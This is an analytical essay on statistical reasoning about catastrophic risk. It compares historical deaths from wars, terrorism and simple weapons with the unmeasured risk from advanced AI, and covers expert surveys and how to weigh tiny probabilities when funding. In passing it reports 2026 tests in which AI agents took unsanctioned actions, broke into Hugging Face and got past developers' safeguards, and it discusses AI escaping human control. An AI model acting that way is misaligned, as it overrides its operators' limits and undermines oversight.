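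### The sizes of wars

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. Clauset tested both ideas with modern statistics in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained the work again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

Clauset used a standard dataset of 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, a power law with an exponent (α) of 1.53 fitted the data well. Clauset compares this pattern to a country where people's heights follow a power law. Most people there would be very short, but occasionally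 someone would be tall enough to change the average for the whole country.

Clauset then asked whether the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it among the deadliest quarter of wars. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance alone could explain the drop, he simulated many alternative histories in which the danger never changed. He kept the year each war began but gave it a death toll drawn at random from those of the 95 real wars.

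About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. About 11 per cent contained a cluster of large wars like the one from 1914 to 1939. The same unchanging model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck.

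Diplomacy and trade may still have made war less likely. Ninety-five wars are a small sample for such a heavy tail, and Clauset says his results rule out only a dramatic change. He also measured wars by absolute deaths rather than by Pinker's measure, deaths as a share of population, because a growing population would make war appear to decline by that measure even if wars stayed the same size.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers a much longer period. Its data include 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that killed more than 3,000 people each, starting with Boudicca's revolt against the Romans. Civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao are included. The tail was again so heavy that a simple fit implied an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive.

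They solved this by stretching the scale of deaths so that the world's whole population, then 7.2 billion, lay infinitely far along it. They fitted the tail on the stretched scale, where the usual methods work, and then converted the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths. They estimated the true average at 36.9 million, about twice as high. The recorded average is lower because a few hundred conflicts will usually not include one of the very largest.

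Errors in the old casualty figures are a fairly weak objection. Cirillo and Taleb accept that the usual toll of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China might be ten times too high. But when they refitted the model 100,000 times, each time removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, the tail remained heavy enough to imply an infinite average in more than 99 per cent of cases. A more serious problem is that much of the gap between the two averages comes from wars larger than any on record, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve holding at sizes nobody has observed.

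They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously. Sixty years without one is therefore weak evidence of a safer world. Clauset's simulations show that each quiet decade adds a little evidence, so Cirillo slightly overstates the point when he writes, in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

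### Whether 11 September was a fluke

Gwern considers the 11 September attacks a fluke. Mueller and Stewart agree, comparing al-Qaeda to Lee Harvey Oswald, a minor figure who "got horribly lucky once". If they are right, a forecaster can reasonably leave the attacks out of the average. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) tested whether the attacks were a fluke, using data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007.

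They first removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people in their data. The next largest was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people in 2007. From the remaining attacks they drew 10,000 random samples, fitted a curve to the larger attacks in each, and calculated how likely the period was to include at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York. Because nobody knows the true shape of the tail, they tried three kinds of curve. A power law gave a probability of 30 to 35 per cent, depending on where the tail began, and two curves with thinner tails gave 19 and 11 per cent, so even the lowest estimate makes such an attack unlikely but not extraordinary.

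Clauset and Woodard also fitted a separate power law to each type of weapon, which bears directly on the comparison with simple weapons.

| Weapon | Estimated chance of at least one attack as deadly as New York's, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 37% | 17–77% |
| Fire | 14% | 1–34% |
| Firearms | 12% | 2–32% |
| Other or unknown | 6% | 0–24% |
| Chemical or biological | 2% | 0–9% |
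| Knives and other sharp objects | 1% | 0–2% |

These figures suggest that terrorists are unlikely to cause mass death with simple blades alone. But the estimate for knives comes from stabbings, so it doesn't cover attackers who use knives to seize an airliner. A new method may also have a different tail from those already on record. The estimate for chemical and biological weapons is low partly because terrorists had rarely used them.

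The whole analysis treats attacks as independent draws from a distribution that does not change. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption in discussing the study. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so Clauset and Woodard gave several forecasts for 2012 to 2021. They put the chance of another attack on the scale of New York's at 19 to 46 per cent if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and at 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400.

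Mueller and Stewart write mainly about terrorism outside war zones, where the evidence is much thinner. Only about 5 per cent of the attacks were in economically developed countries. A curve fitted to all the attacks in those countries gives a 3 per cent chance of one as deadly as 11 September, but a curve fitted only to those that killed at least ten people gives 23 per cent. So 11 September may have been a fluke for rich countries at peace, though not for the world as a whole.

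Mueller and Stewart also reply, rightly, that uneven losses do not prevent sensible analysis. Deaths from tornadoes can vary twentyfold from year to year, and people still analyse them. But American deaths from terrorism fell from 2,982 in 2001 to an average of 8 a year over the next fifteen years, a difference of more than 350 times. A decade of records is therefore a far better guide to tornado deaths than to terrorism deaths.

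### What limits the damage

A long record also shows what has stopped past disasters from growing. For swords and machetes, the main limit is the number of people willing to use them. The eight attackers in Kunming killed about four people each. At that rate, killing a million people would take about 250,000 attackers. Organisers would have to recruit all of them and keep them willing while the victims ran away, hid or fought back. In Rwanda, the killers reached a similar scale only with state support.

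Distance used to be another limit. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war among the Romans could spread to Gaul but could not reach Australia or the Americas. No conflict in their data killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population. They think modern weapons and connections have removed this protection, so a war that starts in one region can now reach everybody.

Neither limit applies to software in the same way. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system, on several continents, without persuading anyone to join. The copies also share faults, so if the system has learned to respond harmfully to some situation, every copy that encounters it may do so at the same moment. A thousand swordsmen are unlikely to make the same mistake at once unless somebody orders them to. Losses from AI could therefore have a heavier tail than losses from blades, even if the typical AI failure is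 trivial.

The tests of 2026 only partly support this argument. The attack on Hugging Face shows that failures can spread across hundreds of copies. But in the tests by AISI and Anthropic, only a small minority of runs led to unsanctioned actions or break-ins. Copies of a system do not always fail together, because their behavior also depends on the task, their access and chance. Engineers who find a shared fault can correct it in every copy. They may also be able to switch all the copies off, if they notice in time and still control the machines.

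### The sceptic's answers

Sceptics can reply that wars fought with simple weapons are heavy-tailed too. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the conflict that killed the largest share of the people then alive was China's Three Kingdoms period, from AD 184 to 280, when soldiers fought with blades, spears and bows. The middle estimate is 38 million dead, or about 19 per cent of a world population of about 200 million. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent, even though it was fought with bombers and atomic weapons.

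This is good evidence against the view that only advanced technology produces extreme disasters, but it needs the same caution as the Mongol figures, because ancient Chinese tolls often rest on tax censuses and include famine. It also shows that swordsmen are less limited than they first appear, since a ruler can raise soldiers by the hundred thousand and a war that breaks up a state can also destroy the food supply. Extreme death tolls come from organised conflict more than from the sword itself, which is why they are so rare in knife attacks by terrorists. Comparing an average year of machete deaths with human extinction is as misleading as starting the count on 12 September. A fair comparison uses either the worst plausible war and the worst plausible AI disaster, or the average for both.

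Clauset found no change in the pattern of war sizes between 1823 and 2003, although armies went from muskets to guided missiles in that time. This gives the sceptic some further support and fits Pinker's view that weapons have little consistent effect on violence. But the data contain no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so we cannot infer from them how large such a war would be.

The sceptic can also answer that the example of dangers A and B assumes what is in dispute. B is worse than A only because its yearly chance of killing a billion people was set at one in a thousand. If that chance were below one in 10,000, A would be worse. Nobody has measured such a probability for superintelligence, and anyone can make an imaginary danger look terrible by attaching a large enough loss to it. If a one in ten million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people counts as 800 deaths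 a year, a writer could invent a hundred such dangers and claim that together they kill 80,000 people a year.

This objection is correct, so the example cannot show that AI is more dangerous than machetes. But the sceptic also needs a probability. Anyone who ranks the machete first because of its death toll assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below the level at which the order reverses, which is one in 10,000 a year with the figures used here. Thirty years without a catastrophe cannot establish that the chance is so low. Ruling out a higher probability with 95 per cent confidence from the record alone would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

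## Judging a danger that has no track record

The figure of 30,000 years comes from a short calculation, which gives the most that any clean record can prove. Suppose a danger has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

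*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten quiet years in a row, we can rule out with 95 per cent confidence a yearly risk above about 26 per cent, because at any higher risk such a run would happen less than one time in twenty. A yearly risk of 20 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent is still possible.

| Years without a catastrophe | Example | Highest yearly risk the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Chatbots in wide use | 53% |
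| 10 | AI since 2016 | 26% |
| 81 | Nuclear exchange between two countries | 3.6% |
| 5,000 | Swords | 0.06% |

People have had swords for about 5,000 years, and no army of swordsmen has wiped out humanity. That record puts the upper limit on the yearly risk more than 400 times lower than a ten-year record would. We also have good reason to think the true risk is much lower still, because someone has to wield every sword.

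Claim 3 is therefore partly right, because a long clean record is evidence of safety. But it is wrong to count ten years without a catastrophe as evidence as strong as 5,000 years without one.

Someone who wants a best guess rather than an upper limit could use the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of catastrophes and two to the number of years, then divides the first by the second. Ten years without a catastrophe then give a yearly risk of one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. But the rule assumes that, before looking at the record, we thought every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, and hardly anyone believes that about the end of the world. A person who started with an estimate of around one in a million would still hold it after those ten years, because with a record this short the answer depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

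### Why the calculation fits AI badly

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. This is roughly true of swords, because a sword made in 1400 was not much more dangerous than one made in 400. But AI systems change every year. The most famous one in 2016 played the board game Go and could not have caused a catastrophe, no matter who used it. Most of the ten-year record therefore covers systems very different from the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

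The record can be misleading when a danger is growing. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is one in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year after that. There is a 90 per cent chance that the first ten years will pass without a catastrophe, but the risk in the eleventh year is about 10 per cent. Someone who judged the danger by its record would feel safer after each year without a catastrophe, even though the risk was doubling.

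Risk can also fall. Commercial flying became much safer as engineers learned from crashes, so anyone judging by an airline's early record would overestimate the danger of flying today. Developers may make AI safer in the same way, but we cannot tell from ten years without a disaster whether the risk is rising or falling.

Counting uses instead of years gives roughly the same limit on the yearly risk, or a higher one if use is growing. People have had many billions of conversations with chatbots and none has led to a catastrophe, so the risk per conversation is at most tiny. But people will have billions more next year, and the yearly limit depends on the tiny risk multiplied by all those conversations. The count also doesn't measure the risk from systems with new abilities, or from old systems that somebody connects to new equipment.

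### Records that only survivors can read

Extinction raises a further problem because nobody survives to look back on it. Imagine 1,000 planets where people face a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, and another 1,000 where the chance is one in a million. After 300 years, about 49 of the dangerous planets and nearly all of the safe ones still have people. Historians on all of these inhabited planets have records of 300 years without an extinction, so they cannot use those records to tell which kind of planet they live on.

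Philosophers disagree about whether survival is still evidence of safety. Some think it is not, because no survivor could have observed anything else. Others reply that about 95 per cent of the planets that still have people are safe, so a survivor who knows nothing else should conclude that her own is probably safe too. If they are right, the calculation for a clean record still works for extinction. The dispute matters less for AI than for older dangers, because ten years of survival would be weak evidence even if they counted in full.

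The problem also arises only for disasters that leave almost nobody alive, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it. For natural dangers, biologists can get around the problem by studying extinctions among other species. Pinker notes that at least 99 per cent of species that ever lived are extinct, and that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. This suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly one in a million a year. The same check isn't available for AI, because no other species has built it.

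### Testing the rule against the past

One way to test claim 3 is to pick a past date, rank dangers by the deaths recorded by then, and compare the ranking with what happened next. Investors call this a backtest.

| Date | Danger | Deaths on record | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1914 | Poison gas in modern war | Practically none | About 90,000 deaths by 1918 |
| July 1945 | Atomic bombs | None | Roughly 110,000 to 210,000 deaths by the end of the year, and no further use in war |
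| August 2001 | Airliners flown into buildings | None | Nearly 3,000 deaths in one morning |
| Late 1930s | Mass gas bombing of European cities | None | None |

In July 1914 the rule would have put gas at the bottom of the list, and so missed a new danger. Some governments had taken this danger more seriously and agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to fire shells filled with asphyxiating gas, though the agreement did not hold. But the rule would also have put artillery far above gas, which was the right order, since artillery went on to kill far more soldiers.

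The rule fails more clearly for the atomic bomb. In a speech in 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes how a newspaper report of the speech annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard later helped to warn President Roosevelt about the bomb, reasoning from physics because there were no deaths to count. After August 1945, the rule would have failed in the opposite direction. Anyone who expected atomic bombs to keep killing at that month's rate would have predicted many millions of deaths that never happened.

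How badly the rule did in August 2001 depends on how we describe the danger. No one had died in an airliner deliberately flown into an office building, but "aircraft used as missiles" had a substantial record, since Japanese pilots killed thousands of Allied sailors in 1944 and 1945 by flying into their ships. Aviation officials played down suicide hijackings because they had no sign that any group was planning one, and that reasoning was something close to claim 3.

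The rule works better for the gas bombing that many Europeans expected in the 1930s. The British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the autumn of 1938, yet no air force dropped gas on European cities during the Second World War. A sceptic who dismissed the danger because such raids had killed nobody would have been right. But the masks and the fear of retaliation may have helped to prevent gas attacks, so we can't be sure how much this case supports the rule. The same sceptic might have dismissed the bombing of cities in general, since air raids had killed only about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. Ordinary explosives and incendiaries later killed hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and Japan.

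British planners in 1937, by contrast, overestimated the danger of bombing. They feared it might kill 600,000 people in two months, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war. Careful calculation can also go badly wrong when there is little experience to check it against. The physicists of July 1945 had an advantage over these planners because they had tested a bomb in the desert on the 16th and seen it work.

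The rule failed in three of these four cases, but that does not show how often it fails in general, because a list like this is not a random sample. People are more likely to remember the bomb that worked than the many secret weapons that did not. The cases can still refute the claim that a danger without a track record never deserves attention, because one counterexample is enough. To learn how often new dangers turn out to be real, a historian would need a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcome, such as every danger that a particular newspaper's experts predicted in 1930.

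### Pinker on prophecies of doom

Pinker thinks such a list would consist mostly of false alarms. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in a newspaper essay adapted from it, he points out that people have predicted the end of the world since at least the Hebrew prophets. His main modern example is the "millennium bug". Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that on 1 January 2000 they would read the year as 1900 and fail, causing planes to crash and power stations to shut down. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. When the day came, even countries and small businesses that had done nothing had no serious trouble.

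That comparison makes the example better than most because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the repairs. It isn't perfect, since a country that did nothing may have been using software that an American company had already fixed. Pinker also says that one false alarm does not make every warning false.

His more original argument is that false alarms do harm. An imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped drive the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. He also fears that a long list of exotic threats will distract people from climate change and nuclear war, because they have limited money, brainpower and worry. Finally, he argues that people may give up, and cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century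 agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved.

These harms are real, but claim 3 would not have prevented the worst of them. Nuclear weapons had already killed more than 100,000 people, so a rule to ignore dangers without a track record would not have ruled out the warnings about the missile gap or the Iraqi bomb. Better intelligence about the weapons would have helped more. The survey doesn't show that warnings make people selfish, because people already inclined to look after themselves may find gloomy forecasts easier to believe.

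Pinker doesn't follow claim 3 consistently either. He calls nuclear war a real and unsolved threat, although no two countries have ever attacked each other with nuclear weapons. He takes it seriously because the weapons exist and physicists know what they do. He thinks the imagined AI disaster makes little sense because it requires designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. This argument is about how the disaster would happen, so we can judge it without counting any deaths.

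The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has criticised Pinker's treatment of these subjects for years. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), he objects to the claim in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that we no longer have to worry about a nuclear world war. He replies that the reasons for worry never went away, and that people merely thought about them less between 1990 and 2014. This objection is strong because Pinker was treating a quiet period as proof of safety. Häggström also says that Pinker repeated his old errors about AI at a 2017 debate in Brussels and added new ones. Häggström had answered one of the new ones minutes earlier, by explaining the difference between a machine's final goals and the goals it would adopt to achieve them.

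Häggström also recommends a rebuttal of Pinker's chapter by Torres, who argues that hardly any scholar of existential risk thinks humanity is doomed, and that most treat the dangers as problems to solve, as Pinker recommends. Torres adds that some dire warnings have been correct. Many people in the 1930s thought politicians who called Hitler a menace were alarmist, and warnings about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the use of the gases responsible. These examples are as hand-picked as Pinker's, so they show that some alarms are true, but we can't use them to estimate how many.

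Pinker has answered that people who fear AI imagine a powerful machine without obvious safeguards and then say it needs them, when any competent engineer would have included them anyway. The 2026 tests count partly against him, because OpenAI's engineers had included safeguards and the agents got past them. But the engineers found out and responded before anybody was hurt, as he would expect.

Every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. We would therefore see Shermer's "zero percent" success rate for apocalyptic predictions however dangerous the world was. Predictions of lesser disasters are a fairer test, and some have come true. For years before 2020, virologists warned that a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic.

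### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom looks at the record of all inventions together. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible discovery. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, but it can't put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

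Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining that atomic bombs were easy to make. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In his example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might try to close physics departments or confiscate glass, but the secret would get out, and a few people would use it. Nobody knew in 1933 how hard the bomb would be to make, so Bostrom thinks we were lucky that it turned out to be hard.

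Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb would be cheap and usable with little training, like a machete, but as destructive as the most advanced weapon in the world. An advanced discovery can therefore lead to a simple weapon. If AI ever gave ordinary people a recipe for such a weapon, it would make little sense to ask whether the AI or the weapon was the greater danger.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is Bostrom's claim that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no institution can reliably solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation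 means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His second claim is well supported, because past inventions are a poor guide to later ones, which build on them and tend to be more powerful. If inventions were instead random draws from an urn that never changed, 1,000 major inventions without a black ball would suggest a chance of at most about 0.3 per cent of drawing one each time. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) uses the urn to quantify the risk of drawing a black ball, and any such attempt has to assume something about how the urn's contents change.

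He is less convincing when he says that humanity has avoided a black ball because "We have just been lucky." If the urn contains no black balls, avoiding them took no luck. Our clean record is consistent with either good luck or an urn without black balls, and the story of the easy bomb shows only that one particular discovery could have gone worse.

Bostrom also notes that some societies have been destroyed by inventions made elsewhere. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for many of the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. So only the societies that won have no record of such a disaster. These cases show that a large gap in technology can be fatal to the weaker side, but the stronger side had human motives, and it is unclear whether a machine would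 behave the same way.

His remedy is more controversial than his diagnosis. A general defence against black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, in some cases before the dangerous technology existed. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that the urn may contain black balls but rejects this policy as unhelpful. A government able to watch everyone could also become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

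### What experts estimate

Since the record can't supply a probability, researchers have asked experts for one. The figures below look contradictory, partly because the questions were different.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half of answers 0.25–12% |
| Skilled forecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38%; three-quarters said 1% or less |
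| Published AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date given | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |
| AI risk specialists, 2025 | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The last row comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79 per cent completed all three. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if companies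 and governments carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 per cent, and their estimates for all the risks stayed at or above 5 per cent.

A catastrophe in this study can be far smaller than extinction. A computer failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, so the 21.5 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than most, and that their panel members are specialists with no record of accurate forecasting. They found the most disagreement about risks without precedent, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

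The latest survey by AI Impacts, a project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016, reached a much broader group. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, all of whom had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the survey a year earlier.

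With so few replies, the result depends heavily on who chose to answer. Among the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question about extinction, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. That is about 760 people, or 4 per cent of the addresses invited. The people who did not reply may well hold similar views, but the survey cannot show that they do. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in the previous round because many of the questions seemed to him to come from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom.

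The wording of a question also makes a large difference. The researchers thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They said 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation, though the two questions sound almost the same. Their answer to the first question was 2061 in the 2016 survey, so it moved by nearly twenty years in eight years. Their other forecasts may well change too.

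The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, takes more care over accuracy. It asks a panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI, then checks how accurate they were, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. In late spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of humanity. Bloomberg concludes that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, and that it probably won't, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

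The 2022 figures in the table come from an earlier tournament run by the same institute, in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The institute also helped with a survey of national security specialists, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes in *AI and the Future of National Security*. In that survey, 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050.

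Some prominent people give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable. In the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

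### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Hinton says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, which raises doubts about a figure such as 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such a figure is of very little use to a government. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

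A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by working from a theory. Astronomers, for example, use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to calculate how often large ones should happen. Neither method works for a superintelligence escaping human control, because nothing in the past is much like it and we have no comparable theory of how AI and the governments that regulate it will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower ones from skilled forecasters.

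Narayanan and Kapoor show why forecasters' past accuracy is a poor guide to whose estimates of rare disasters to trust. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Their scores on ordinary questions would be so close that telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. Some scoring methods even reward exaggeration, because there is no limit to the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens.

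This is the best argument against taking the surveys at face value, but it also applies to low estimates, since nobody can check those either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader who replied to the essay likewise asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the danger is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted policies that would also help if the danger is large.

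A government can't avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If the government normally spends up to $10 million to save a life, the precaution is worth buying whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent. A minister who turns it down because the probability is unknown makes the same choice as one who believes it is below 0.2 per cent. The government still has to decide about the precaution even if it dismisses long-range forecasts made with low confidence, as *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* says we ought to.

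Whether advanced AI or simple weapons are the greater danger depends on where the true risk lies within the disputed range. Spread over the years to 2100, the skilled forecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent is about one in 20,000 a year. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is an average of about 400,000 deaths a year, more than guns cause outside war. If the true risk is ten times lower, the average is about 40,000, fewer than guns cause. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can tell from the available evidence which of these cases is true, so nobody can say with confidence that the machete or the rifle is a greater danger than advanced AI.

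Their political argument is stronger. They think a democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the numbers first. This is a reasonable burden of proof, but governments don't apply it everywhere. A company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it to the public, even if the medicine has never harmed anybody. Regulators can ask for this because the company can try the medicine on a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill. Developers can test an AI system in a similar way while its mistakes stay small, but they can't be sure the mistakes will stay small if the system might escape human control.

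## Deciding what to spend on each danger

Governments and donors still have to divide their budgets even if nobody can show which danger is greater. Claim 4 is that the money should go to the known dangers. Whether it should depends on marginal value, which is the harm that the next unit of money prevents.

### What the next dollar buys

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money, estimate the harm an extra dollar would prevent by multiplying three factors. *Size* is the harm a danger causes. *Tractability* is the share of that harm that disappears when spending on it rises by 1 per cent. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which an extra dollar raises spending, which is higher when people spend little already.

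Suppose one danger kills 200,000 people a year and governments spend $20 billion a year on it. A second has an expected harm of 20,000 deaths a year, and governments spend $20 million a year on it. In both cases, a 1 per cent rise in spending prevents 0.1 per cent of the deaths. For the first danger, an extra $200 million saves 200 people, at $1 million each. For the second, an extra $200,000 saves 20 people, at $10,000 each. Extra money saves a hundred times as many lives per dollar when spent on the second danger, because so little is already spent on it.

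These figures are invented, and the result depends on the two dangers being equally easy to reduce. If nobody knows how to reduce the second danger, money spent on it saves no one, however neglected it is. This is the best argument for claim 4. The usual reply is that people learn what to fund by doing research. That justifies some research, but it doesn't determine how much.

### A certain benefit and a tiny chance

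A foundation with $10 million might have to choose between two proposals that each cost the full amount. The first would certainly prevent 1,000 deaths from known causes. The second would cut by one in a million the chance of an event that kills a billion people. A billion divided by a million is 1,000, so each proposal would save 1,000 lives on average, at $10,000 a life.

If the second estimate is ten times too high, the true cut in risk is one in ten million, the money saves 100 lives on average, and the proposal is ten times worse than the first. The foundation would probably never find out, because the event would almost certainly have turned out the same without its money. If the first proposal fell short, the foundation could find out by counting the deaths after a year or two, and then spend its money elsewhere.

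The estimate could also be ten times too low. If the two errors are equally likely, the second proposal saves either 100 or 10,000 lives, an average of 5,050, which makes it look five times better than the certain one. But foundations favour proposals with high estimates. If twenty teams send in equally good proposals and each estimate is off by some random factor, the highest estimate will come from the team that erred most in its own favour. A careful funder therefore marks down all such estimates, especially those with the least evidence behind them. The funder would mark down estimates of AI risk heavily, because they differ by far more than a factor of ten.

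### Whether tiny probabilities should decide a budget

Some people would reject the second proposal even if its estimate were exactly right. The $10 million has a 999,999 in a million chance of changing nothing, while 1,000 people die whom it could have saved if spent elsewhere. Bostrom wrote a dialogue about where judging by expected gain can lead. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back an enormous reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make the expected gain positive.

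Pascal could protect himself by ignoring every chance below, say, one in 10,000, but what this rule allows depends on how people divide up the work. A funder who followed it could support a programme of 100 projects that each cut a risk by one in a million, because together they cut it by one in 10,000, but would have to reject each project if it were proposed separately.

Ordinary safety work also relies on tiny probabilities. Aircraft designers try to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure below about one in a billion per hour of flight. They calculate that chance from the known failure rates of parts, whereas the mugger made his number up. A funder should therefore ask where a small probability came from before deciding whether it is too small to matter.

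People can also confuse a small effect on a large danger with a small danger. If an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening, spending $10 million might change that chance by only one in a million. Rejecting the spending because "one in a million" sounds like science fiction would be a mistake, since that figure is the effect of the money, not the chance of the event.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

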